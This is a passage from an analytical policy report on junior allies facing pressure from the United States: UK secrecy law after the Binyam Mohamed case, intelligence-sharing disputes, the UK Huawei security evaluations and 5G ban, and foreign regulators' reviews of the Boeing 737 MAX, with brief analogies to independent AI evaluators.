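Parliament later closed the legal route Mohamed had used. Section 17 of the Justice and Security Act 2013 forbids courts to order the disclosure of "sensitive information" in *Norwich Pharmacal* claims and similar cases. The term covers anything that an intelligence service holds or supplied, or that derives from or relates to one. A minister can add other information by certifying that disclosure would harm national security or international relations. The courts can review the certificate, but intelligence service information is exempt without one.

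Under this law, Mohamed's request for the documents would almost certainly have failed at the outset, and the judges would have had no reason to write the seven paragraphs.

Section 6 covers other civil cases, such as claims for damages. It allows senior courts to hear sensitive evidence in a closed material procedure that excludes the claimant. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents the claimant's interests but cannot speak to the claimant after seeing the secret material (UK Human Rights Blog, *When can a Closed Material Procedure be used?*, 2017). A minister or any party can apply for the procedure. According to the *Justice and Security Act 2013 Explanatory Notes*, a court can also start it on its own initiative, but it is not available in criminal cases.

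Kenneth Clarke, the justice secretary who introduced the plans, argued that *Norwich Pharmacal* claims amounted to "legal tourism" that no other country allowed. In a letter defending the bill, the UK government also claimed that some allies had already taken measures to restrict intelligence exchanges with Britain. Ministers also argued that without closed hearings, the government could not use secret evidence to defend itself and might have to settle claims it could have won. It had paid settlements to Mohamed and other former Guantánamo prisoners in 2010.

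Critics replied that a trial is unfair if one side cannot see the evidence. Many special advocates opposed extending the system they worked in, because they could not ask their clients to explain or rebut the secret material. In *Legislative Scrutiny*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined whether the government had shown any need for the change and whether the two sides would still be on equal terms. The UK Supreme Court has since pointed out that judges can't adopt closed hearings without Parliament's authority, even where such hearings strike a fair balance. Webber made a broader complaint, accusing both governments of using secrecy claims to cover up whatever might embarrass them.

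The Act gave allies a firmer assurance that British courts would not release their secrets, but it also took away an excuse for British ministers. In 2010 they could tell Washington that they had fought publication in court and lost, and American officials knew from their own courts that this could happen. A minister who publishes similar material now has to take responsibility for the decision, and an angry ally can reasonably treat it as a choice.

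### Whether Washington carried out the threat

No public evidence shows that the United States cut a particular supply of intelligence to Britain after the seven paragraphs appeared. The White House expressed disappointment, but Inter Press Service reported that American officials played down claims about the effect of the ruling. Clarke's later reference to restrictions is the best evidence that something changed, but he did not name the allies or describe the measures, and he was trying to win support for a bill. Neither government would normally announce a modest reduction, so we can conclude only that any cut was too small to become public.

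New Zealand's case is clearer, because the United States announced what it was doing. David Lange's Labour government took office in 1984 with a policy of excluding nuclear weapons, but the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny whether its ships carried them. Late that year the United States asked to send the destroyer USS *Buchanan*, which was unlikely to be nuclear-armed. According to NZHistory, a government website, Lange believed the public would see the ship's arrival as a surrender whatever it carried. New Zealand refused the visit on 4 February 1985.

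Within days Washington cut military ties and reduced diplomatic contact, and it later withdrew its security guarantee. Sources disagree about how much intelligence New Zealand lost. The Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* describes a complete end to intelligence sharing. Time's *Diplomacy a rise in the temperature*, written during the dispute, mentions only "some intelligence sharing", and NZHistory refers to "visible" intelligence ties. The Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand* reports that the United States withdrew from agreements on military intelligence.

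The narrower accounts fit the later evidence better. The New Zealand journalist Nicky Hager, who interviewed intelligence staff for *Secret Power* (1996), found that cooperation on intercepted communications had continued and expanded. In 1989 New Zealand opened a satellite interception station at Waihopai that served the whole Five Eyes alliance. Australia and Britain could still share their own intelligence with New Zealand, although the control principle barred them from passing on American reports without permission.

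The rest took a generation to return, and New Zealand kept its ban throughout. Relations improved after Bush met the prime minister, Helen Clark, in 2007, and the two countries signed the Wellington Declaration in 2010, according to ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories. Intelligence sharing was fully restored in August 2009, according to a leaked American cable that New Zealand newspapers published in December 2010. The governments had kept the restoration quiet. The US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, announced renewed military and intelligence cooperation in 2012, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear-free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling* (2012).

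Washington feared that other allies, particularly Japan, would copy New Zealand, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. That gave it a reason to make the punishment last. Other allies were much less likely to copy a British court ruling about one prisoner.

New Zealand in 1985 and Canada in 2003 both lost some American intelligence after publicly refusing military cooperation, though neither had published an unwelcome finding. Most sharing of intercepted communications continued in both cases. The United States uses what its partners collect, so cutting them off would have reduced its own supply. A company can more easily withdraw early access to an AI model, because doing so does not damage a joint operation.

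These cases can't show how often threats succeed. A threat that works never has to be carried out, and if the junior partner gives in privately, the public may not learn about it. The threat in Mohamed's case would have worked if journalists and his lawyers had not challenged the High Court's judgment of February 2009. The known cases may also make defiance look safer than it is, since governments are more likely to defy a partner when they expect a mild response.

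### When junior partners hold back

The control principle also protects intelligence that a junior partner shares, and it covers how the recipient uses that intelligence as well as whether the recipient publishes it. In 2025, at least two American allies appear to have used this control to limit what the United States received.

The Dutch case is better documented. In April, the Dutch services were still sharing data with the Americans despite former officials' concerns, according to DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025). In October, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, who led the civilian and military services, told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* on the record that they had become more cautious. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) links this to what they saw as President Trump's increasingly autocratic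 course, and reports that the Dutch services were working more closely with European ones. Reesink confirmed that the services sometimes no longer shared certain things.

They decided case by case what to share and still described relations with the American agencies as excellent, the Odessa Journal reported. The public doesn't know how much they withheld. In *Letter to Director Gabbard regarding intelligence sharing*, Himes and Castro (2025), two members of Congress, told the American intelligence director that the reduction included intelligence on Russia. They also quoted Akerboom's warning that his service must be alert to the politicisation of its intelligence and to human rights violations.

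The evidence that Britain withheld intelligence comes mainly from unnamed sources. On 11 November 2025, Bertrand reported for CNN in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* that Britain had stopped telling the United States about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean. American forces had been destroying such boats and killing the people aboard. The sources said Britain considered the attacks illegal and did not want to be complicit. Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* reported that the pause had begun more than a month earlier.

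Neither government confirmed the pause. A spokesman for the British prime minister refused to comment on intelligence matters but did not deny the report. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, denied it and said that nothing had impeded American operations, according to NBC News' *U.K. withholds intelligence on alleged drug boats over U.S. strikes, sources say*. But American officials indicated to The New York Times, in an account quoted by The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*, that losing the British information would not seriously weaken operations in the region. Their comment suggests that the pause was real but had little effect on the United States.

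Canada reportedly chose a milder course. Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025) cites CNN's sources as saying that Canada would keep working with the US Coast Guard but did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes. This condition is an ordinary use of the control principle, though Canada would have to trust the Americans to respect it.

Colombia had more to withhold. Its president, Gustavo Petro, publicly ordered the security services to suspend intelligence sharing while the attacks continued. According to figures from a member of Congress cited by The Week, Colombia had supplied about 85% of the usable intelligence at the American task force for the region. But within days Petro's interior minister said that cooperation would continue, so it is unclear how much intelligence the United States lost.

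The British and Dutch services refused to help with actions they objected to, which is different from publishing a finding that embarrasses an ally. Britain also had a legal reason to refuse, because a state that knowingly assists another's breach of international law can share responsibility for it. If the CNN report was right, Britain expressed a serious disagreement with Washington for more than a month without telling the public. That was probably safer than announcing that the strikes were illegal, because Rubio could then deny that anything had happened.

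## British security findings on Huawei under American pressure

Britain has never confirmed that it stopped sharing intelligence about drug boats, but it disagreed with Washington much more openly over Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In January 2020 British security experts advised that mobile operators could use a limited amount of Huawei equipment in their 5G networks, while the United States wanted them to use none. Six months later the experts changed their advice and ministers announced a ban. Both sets of advice are public, so readers can check how far the ban was based on technical findings.

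### A testing centre that Huawei paid for

In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre and supplied the equipment and source code that the centre's engineers examined. The centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018, and they needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Three recruits failed that vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

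Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that Huawei's cyber security evaluation centre could be independent. According to the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the national security adviser, the committee wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the staff or, failing that, the government to oversee the centre more closely. The government chose oversight and set up a supervisory board in early 2014. By 2018 its chair was Ciaran Martin, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from Huawei's British subsidiary, government departments, BT and Vodafone.

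The HCSEC Oversight Board printed its rules in its *Annual Report 2018*. It worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in a dispute. Members had to keep information confidential unless its owner agreed to release it, and the national security adviser decided who received the board's reports. The board therefore had no guaranteed right to publish. Huawei could ask it to omit commercially sensitive matters but had no veto, and the board agreed to consider such requests as long as it could still report the risks.

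Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with the centre's budget, staffing, choice of tests or reports. They found no major concerns in the audits for 2017 or 2018.

### What the engineers found

In 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In July 2018 the board reduced this to "only limited assurance".

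One reason was that the centre's engineers could not show that the source code they read matched the software running on British networks. To check, they had to build the code themselves and get a binary, the version that runs on a machine, equivalent to the one in use. They tried this with four products and by mid-2018 had succeeded with one, but no British operator could use that version. The board also worried that third-party software in many products would lose its normal support in 2020, years before operators were due to retire the equipment.

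The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, published that March, was harsher. The NCSC had found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security, and the board saw no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. HCSEC had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018.

The board gave examples from the software for Huawei's 4G base stations. One version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security component, in four different releases. A later version had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

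The centre also counted how often the base station software used unsafe functions to copy data. These functions don't check that the data will fit in the space set aside for it, so an attacker may be able to overwrite other parts of the memory. About 11% of the direct calls to one common type of copying function were unsafe, although Huawei's own rules had required safe coding since 2013. In some places programmers had given an unsafe function a safe-sounding name. The board suspected that some of them were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

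Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements, but the board had seen no detailed plan. Huawei (2019) also overstated the board's findings by claiming they confirmed that its equipment had no "backdoors". The NCSC had said only that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and the centre still couldn't prove that the code it read was the code running in British networks.

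The board, whose deputy chair was a Huawei executive, agreed both reports unanimously and stated that neither had a confidential annex. Huawei may have softened some of the wording, but the main findings were still very damaging. They took time to reach the public. The centre had described many of the same problems in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected, but the board's published verdict was still reassuring in 2017.

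These reports show that an evaluator can publish criticism of the company that pays for it and supplies its access. But the British government had much more power over Huawei than AISI has over an American AI developer. Huawei wanted to sell equipment in Britain, and operators relied on the NCSC's advice about whether to buy it. Withholding source code would have put those sales at risk. The findings also suited the American government, so the board had no reason to fear its reaction.

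### The British case for a 35% limit

The UK government began a review of telecommunications suppliers in October 2018. The NCSC led the technical work, and the consultancy KPMG contributed an economic analysis, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. In July 2019 the government postponed its decision on individual companies because of recent American actions against the supply chain. It announced the result on 28 January 2020.

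The NCSC (2020) classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor. It noted that Chinese law could compel the company to harm Britain, that the Chinese state had carried out cyberattacks on British interests, and that Huawei's engineering was poor. It advised operators to keep Huawei out of the core of their networks, which manages connections and holds sensitive data, and away from certain sites important to national security. Huawei could supply equipment for the access network, which connects phones to the core through masts and antennas, but this equipment could make up no more than 35% of an operator's 5G base stations and carry no more than 35% of the operator's traffic.

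The limit was a compromise between two risks. More Huawei equipment would give a hostile state more opportunities, but Britain had only three major suppliers of mobile access equipment: Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia. Without Huawei, a serious fault at one of the other two could affect a much larger share of the country's networks.

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) records that the NCSC called the 35% figure a judgement, not a scientific calculation. Two witnesses thought it was close to Huawei's existing market share, which suggests the cost to operators may have influenced the figure. But the NCSC firmly told the committee that cyber security alone could not justify excluding Huawei completely.

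### The American case for exclusion

American officials argued that 5G would erase the distinction between a network's core and its edge, on which Britain's plan relied. 5G networks can respond faster by processing data close to the user, so sensitive functions may move out of the core and towards the masts. Robert Strayer, the State Department's senior cyber security official, rejected any distinction between core and edge. Senator Tom Cotton told the Defence Committee that American, Australian and Japanese experts all disagreed with the NCSC.

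Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, replied that even if the sensitive functions were more widely spread, engineers could still group them and separate them from the rest. The two sides agreed on much of the threat but disagreed about whether a well-designed network could contain it. Neither could settle the question by observation because full 5G networks were only starting to appear.

Many British critics took the American side. Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of the Secret Intelligence Service, and Julian Lewis, then chair of the Defence Committee, both endorsed the Henry Jackson Society's *Defending Our Data* (2019), which opposed Huawei's involvement. British ministers who later moved towards the American position were therefore also moving towards the view of a large group in their own party.

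In February 2019 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, told Fox Business that the United States would be unable to share information with countries that put Huawei equipment in critical systems. In February 2020, after the British decision, the US ambassador to Germany, Richard Grenell, wrote that Trump had asked him to warn that any country using an untrustworthy 5G supplier would jeopardise high-level intelligence sharing. The United States had made a similar threat over Binyam Mohamed, but this time the British government defied it and published its reasons.

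British officials probably thought the risk of losing American intelligence was small. Shortly before the January decision, the head of MI5, Andrew Parker, told the Financial Times he had no reason to think it would happen. The House of Commons Defence Committee later accepted that Huawei equipment in commercial networks did not affect Britain's ability to share sensitive information safely, because the government kept its secret communications separate. Cutting intelligence sharing would therefore have been more a political penalty than a technical precaution. Ministers assured the committee that the relationship had not suffered, and no public evidence shows that Washington carried out the threat.

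### How American sanctions changed the equipment

The United States then changed what Huawei could make. It had put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of companies subject to export restrictions, in May 2019, but the restrictions generally covered foreign-made products only if more than 25% of the content was American. Huawei had also stockpiled parts and could replace many American chips with its own designs. The NCSC took this into account in January 2020 and still thought the risk manageable.

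On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department closed most of the gaps in its restrictions on Huawei. Under the new rule, a foreign factory needed an American licence to make Huawei-designed chips with equipment based on controlled American technology, however little American material the chips contained. The software that engineers use to design advanced chips also depended on American companies.

The NCSC considered four possibilities in its analysis of the new rule. Huawei could break American law, which the company said it would not do and Britain would not accept. It could redesign its products around ordinary chips from other companies, which would be difficult given its engineering record. It could build new design tools and factories without American technology, which would normally take decades. Finally, the US government could relent, which seemed unlikely.

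If Huawei managed to keep supplying equipment, the centre would have to examine unfamiliar products made with untested tools under great time pressure. The NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in them. The sanctions also obstructed testing. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List, so Huawei could not send it affected equipment or designs. The United States had partly disabled an ally's evaluator without giving it any orders, much as US export controls on AI models could have done to AISI in 2026. The NCSC arranged to move the centre out of Huawei's ownership, and by the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* it belonged to a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited.

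The NCSC now advised operators not to use any 5G equipment that Huawei had redesigned because of the sanctions. On 14 July the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, announced a stricter policy.

| Huawei equipment | NCSC advice, January 2020 | NCSC advice, July 2020 | Ministers' decision, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G core | None | None | None |
| New 5G access equipment, redesigned after the sanctions | Up to 35% | None | No purchases after 2020 |
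| New 5G access equipment, unchanged design | Up to 35% | Up to 35% | No purchases after 2020 |
| 5G access equipment already installed | Up to 35% | Up to 35% | Remove by end of 2027 |
| New full-fibre broadband equipment | Up to 35% | Allowed for a transition period | Stop buying, probably within two years |

In *2020 Statement on Huawei*, Dowden (2020) estimated that the January limits had already delayed 5G by a year and cost up to £1 billion. The ban on purchases would add another year and up to £500 million, and removing installed equipment would add hundreds of millions more. In total, he expected a delay of two to three years and a cost of up to £2 billion. Parliament gave ministers the legal powers in 2021, and the government issued binding orders to operators in October 2022.

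### Pressure or new facts

Fortune (2020) reported that Britain had "finally given in to pressure" from the United States and Conservative MPs, though the magazine also attributed the decision largely to the sanctions. Trump claimed personal credit for persuading many countries to reject Huawei. The British government maintained that it had followed new technical advice.

The government's account of the NCSC's part in the decision is more convincing, because the NCSC had warned of the problem in advance. Its January advice noted that the Entity List might affect the future availability and reliability of Huawei's products, according to the South China Morning Post's *British cybersecurity officials publicise distrust of Huawei*. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) adds that the experts had made clear in January that further sanctions could change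 their assessment.

The new advice was also narrower than Washington wanted. The NCSC still thought operators could safely separate the core from the rest of the network. It let them keep installed equipment and continue buying Huawei's fibre equipment for a time, because only one other large supplier was available. It concluded that the dangers of quickly removing Huawei from all British networks "far outweighed" those of keeping the equipment. These exceptions suggest that the experts did not simply give in to American demands.

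Yet the new facts were themselves a form of American pressure, since a change in American law had cut off Huawei's chips. Losing the chips for any reason would have forced Huawei to redesign its equipment, and the NCSC would have had the same doubts about the results. But because the cause was American policy, the NCSC also expected Washington to tighten the rules again if Huawei found a way around them. The NCSC could reasonably consider this when judging whether a supplier was reliable, but it also meant that the United States could change British advice without winning the argument about 5G networks.

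Ministers went further than the advice required. Dowden told the House of Commons that the National Security Council had considered "wider geostrategic considerations" as well as the NCSC's findings. He attributed the 2027 deadline to MPs who wanted Huawei removed altogether. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had voted against the government on the issue. A few days after the July announcement, the Observer reported that officials had privately told Huawei that the ban was partly geopolitical and followed heavy pressure from Trump.

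China was pressing Britain to keep Huawei. Its ambassador reportedly told business leaders that dropping the company could endanger Chinese plans to build nuclear power stations in Britain. Ministers were bound to displease either China or the United States, and they chose to satisfy the United States, which was also their main source of shared intelligence.

Most likely, the experts honestly revised their assessment because the facts had changed, and ministers used it to adopt a policy they also wanted for political reasons. The public has not seen earlier drafts of the NCSC's analysis and so can't rule out that officials chose the most convenient of several defensible conclusions. HCSEC's findings from its 2019 tests didn't inform the public debate because the pandemic and the work on sanctions delayed the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* until September, two months after the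 ban.

The Defence Committee agreed that the decision rested on technical grounds, but thought ministers should have started removing Huawei sooner to protect Britain's alliances. Its view has an advantage for independent evaluators, because they don't have to change a finding to justify the policy if ministers openly defer to an ally for diplomatic reasons.

### Australia moved first

Australia had effectively excluded Huawei from its 5G networks on 23 August 2018, almost two years before Britain. The government announced that it would not accept suppliers likely to be subject to a foreign government's directions "that conflict with Australian law". It named neither Huawei nor China, but Huawei soon confirmed that Australia had banned it.

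The decision followed the Australians' own research. Reuters reported in *Hobbling Huawei* (2019) that hackers at the Australian Signals Directorate had tested how much damage they could do with access to equipment in another country's 5G network. The results alarmed Australian leaders, who shared their concerns with Washington. Simeon Gilding, a former senior official at the directorate, wrote in January 2020 that his team had looked for ways to make high-risk equipment safe but found none good enough. He thought Britain's plan was a mistake.

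The United States may have influenced Australia's 2018 decision to bar Huawei from 5G networks. A US House committee had warned against Huawei in 2012, and Trump signed a law restricting federal agencies' use of its equipment ten days before Australia announced its decision. But Australia had already barred Huawei from its national broadband network in March 2012, seven months before the committee reported. Its 2018 ban also went further than American restrictions, which did not yet bar Huawei from private 5G networks. Canada, which was at least as dependent on Washington, did not announce a ban until 2022.

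Australia and Britain received much of the same allied intelligence but reached opposite conclusions, partly because their circumstances differed. Britain had managed Huawei's presence in its networks since the early 2000s, had a centre whose staff knew the company's faults in detail, and would have to replace a lot of equipment if it banned the company. Australia had no such centre, and its officials gave more weight to what China might do in a future crisis than to the faults engineers could find in existing code.

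The Australian decision shows that a junior partner can lead, but because it supported American policy, it does not show that Australia would publish a finding Washington disliked. Australia took a greater risk with China, which bought about a third of its exports. Australia was less open than Britain about its evidence. The directorate's head, Mike Burgess, explained the technical reasoning in a speech in October 2018, two months after the decision, but the government did not publish the underlying tests. When Cotton cited Australian experts against the NCSC in 2020, British MPs could read the NCSC's detailed findings on Huawei but not the Australian tests that supposedly contradicted its advice.

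## Foreign aviation regulators and the Boeing 737 MAX

When aviation regulators approve a foreign aircraft, they rely largely on the regulator in the manufacturer's country, which for Boeing is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They seldom examine the aircraft as closely as British engineers examined Huawei's source code. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators had all approved the model after the FAA did. Each had noticed something about its controls that later mattered, but none had stopped it from flying.

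### Certification and validation

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new model, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is a regulator's approval of the design. The regulator in the manufacturer's country checks the design against safety standards by reviewing calculations, watching tests and flying the aircraft. Regulators elsewhere then validate the certificate by checking whether the first regulator's decisions satisfy their own rules, usually focusing on new features and points where the two sets of rules differ. Under bilateral agreements, such as the EU-US agreement that took effect in 2011, each side accepts much of the other's work.

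A validating regulator can question the certifying regulator in writing and refuse approval, but it has good reasons not to repeat all of the certifying regulator's work. David Turnbull, who ran aircraft certification at Transport Canada, told Canadian MPs that if every country interpreted the same rule differently, manufacturers would in effect have to certify their aircraft again each time (House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities, *Evidence*, 2020). Canada, the EU and Brazil also have large aircraft manufacturers and want the FAA to accept their approvals promptly.

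Like many regulators, the FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written after the crashes by an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the MAX to Boeing. The MAX was also legally a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to reassess only the parts it had changed and those the changes affected. Foreign regulators that accepted the FAA's conclusions were therefore often accepting conclusions that Boeing had reached.

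### How MCAS worked

Boeing began the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its new engines were too large to fit under the 737's low wings in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that the new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test manoeuvre, pilots pulling back on the control column felt its resistance decrease, which FAA rules did not allow.

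Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When MCAS detected a high angle of attack, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On both fatal flights, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down, then did so again after the pilots had corrected it.

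### What Boeing told regulators

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, if they emphasised that it was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted to avoid both, because airlines would pay less to retrain their pilots if the MAX seemed almost identical to the older 737. The group decided to call the system MCAS internally but present it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. They also agreed to make sure a presentation to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) matched this description. A Boeing employee whose job included acting for the FAA approved the plan.

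Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the House committee that its staff had repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA some documents that mentioned MCAS, but concluded that the company had downplayed it. Both accounts can be true, since a reviewer may know that a system exists without knowing how much it can do.

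In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. Its engineers later made MCAS much more aggressive and extended it to low speeds, but Boeing did not update all the certification documents to match. In 2016, it got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

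The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had spread its information about MCAS across many documents and separate groups at the FAA. Boeing's submissions did not give the FAA's technical staff the key details of the system's design, its inputs or the limits of its power. Because the FAA did not fully understand the danger, it could hardly explain it to foreign regulators.

### What foreign reviewers noticed

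EASA came close to identifying one of the difficulties that 737 MAX pilots would face. Pilots normally adjusted the stabiliser with electric thumb switches. In a document issued in February 2016, EASA noted that these switches might not be enough in some conditions, including speeds above 230 knots with the flaps retracted. Pilots might then have to turn a wheel by hand, which they rarely did in flight. FAA specialists had also questioned whether this arrangement complied with the rules.

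EASA accepted the confusing trim control because the conditions were rare and because procedures and training would "clearly explain" what to do. But *Regulators knew before crashes that 737 MAX trim control was confusing* (Freed, 2019) reported that American Airlines' 1,400-page manual for the MAX did not list the conditions. A source at Lion Air, whose aircraft was the first to crash, told Freed that the airline's training materials had not mentioned them either. EASA's finding was in a document that anyone could read online. Its mistake was to approve the aircraft by relying on training that, at least at these two airlines, did not cover the problem.

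Canada's reviewers questioned how Boeing had shown that the MAX met a basic rule about stalls. They put the question in a concern paper, Canada's term for a formal query to the certifying regulator. Boeing wanted approval in June 2017 so that it could deliver aircraft to Canadian airlines on time. Transport Canada wrote in the paper that it would postpone the matter "to avoid delivery delays to our operators", and it approved the MAX without an answer. It planned to return to the question when it reviewed the larger 737-9.

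Turnbull told MPs that regulators often left such questions open, and that his staff had initially decided this one was not a safety concern. They eventually learned that the system containing MCAS helped identify a stall rather than prevent one. An earlier answer might have led them to ask more about MCAS, but would not necessarily have revealed that it depended on a single sensor. The paper is still the clearest written evidence that a foreign regulator put off a technical question for commercial reasons. The pressure came from a delivery schedule, and the paper contains no sign of a threat from Washington.

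According to ANAC's *Operational Evaluation Report* (2021), a team from ANAC, the Brazilian regulator, went to Miami in October 2017 to assess the training Boeing proposed for pilots moving to the MAX from an older 737. In January 2018 ANAC published an evaluation that required training on MCAS, and airlines had to prove they had provided it before they could fly the MAX in Brazil. The FAA board that decided on training for American pilots was not fully aware of what MCAS did.

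ANAC had therefore publicly set a stricter condition than the FAA nine months before the first crash. This shows that a validating regulator could learn enough about MCAS to treat it as important, but not that ANAC knew what a faulty sensor could do. Pilots elsewhere did not benefit from ANAC's condition. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* describes MCAS as largely unknown before the first crash.

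### Between the crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling a stabiliser that moved when it should not, but the order did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November. Regulators around the world passed on the instructions without requiring formal training, but Canada and its airlines added their own training within two weeks of the crash. Nicholas Robinson, the head of civil aviation at Transport Canada, believed that no other country had done so.

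In December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never corrected MCAS, the MAX fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The agency let the MAX keep flying because it expected a software fix by July 2019.

The estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false activation. Let *n* be the number of dangerous false activations over the fleet's lifetime and *f* the share that pilots fail to handle. Then

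expected crashes = *n* × *f*.

With *f* at 1%, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 such activations. If *f* were 5% and everything else stayed the same, the FAA would have expected 75 crashes, or more than two a year. Boeing's own simulator test was a reason to doubt the lower figure.

This assumption mattered particularly to foreign regulators because most MAX aircraft flew for airlines outside the United States. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that large American airlines could hire only pilots with 1,500 hours of experience, while some other countries had no such rule for co-pilots. It criticised a related assumption in Boeing's certification work for not allowing for these differences. It also observed that after an accident, other regulators were "reliant on the State of Design to act in their interest", while that state applied its own view of acceptable risk.

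International rules also restricted what the FAA could share. A country that takes part in another's accident investigation may not disclose the investigation's progress or findings without the investigating country's consent. This resembles the control principle in intelligence, except that here Indonesia controlled the information and the United States needed permission to share it. The rule may not have covered the FAA's own risk estimate, and it is unclear whether foreign regulators saw that estimate before the second crash.

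### Who grounded the MAX first

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. By then 59 airlines were flying 387 MAX aircraft, 74 of them in American fleets.

| March 2019 | Other countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China grounds the MAX, followed by Indonesia. Gol, the only Brazilian airline with the model, stops flying it | The FAA tells foreign regulators it has no data that would justify action |
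| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland and others ground it. EASA acts for the whole EU | The FAA repeats that it has "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
| 13 | Canada closes its airspace to the MAX, and Brazil suspends it | The FAA grounds it at 3 p.m. |

China was in a trade dispute with Washington, so it may have had motives besides safety. That doesn't apply to Australia, Britain or Canada, which are among America's closest allies. All three publicly contradicted the FAA about an American company's best-selling product within three days of the crash.

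EASA's *Safety Directive 2021-01* (2021) cites a 2018 EU regulation that lets the agency bind foreign airlines holding its permission to fly to Europe. EASA had issued its first such directive on the MAX on 12 March 2019. It did not need the FAA's agreement to keep the aircraft out of European airspace, whoever owned it.

The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, pointed out on 12 March that no other regulator had given the FAA data that would warrant action. He was probably right about the data, but the crash record alone was a reason to worry. Airliners worldwide then averaged about one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Suppose the MAX had made 650,000 flights. At the usual rate, the expected number of fatal crashes, λ, would be 0.22 to 0.26, and the chance of two or more would be

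1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 2–3%.

Both aircraft were new and both had crashed within minutes of take-off, which made a shared cause more likely, though a defender of the FAA could argue that with many models in service, one will occasionally have several crashes by chance. Regulators who suspended MAX flights on 11 and 12 March judged that a few weeks of cancelled flights would do less harm than a third crash. The FAA wanted evidence of a shared cause before grounding the aircraft.

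The FAA got that evidence on the morning of 13 March, largely from Boeing. The company told Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, that it had found a part in the wreckage showing that the flaps were up, as they had to be for MCAS to activate. It also overlaid the two flights' paths to show how similar they were. Bahrami said he then walked to Elwell's office and told him they needed to ground the fleet.

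Transport Canada cited newly analysed satellite data the same day, which supports the FAA's claim that the evidence had changed. But by then the United States was the last major country still flying the MAX, and political pressure may also have influenced the FAA in its decision to ground the plane. The other regulators did not have to persuade the FAA before their own groundings could take effect.

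### The joint review

On 1 June 2019 the FAA formally set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of America's accident investigation board, chaired the review. The other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA's members had worked on the MAX's certification.

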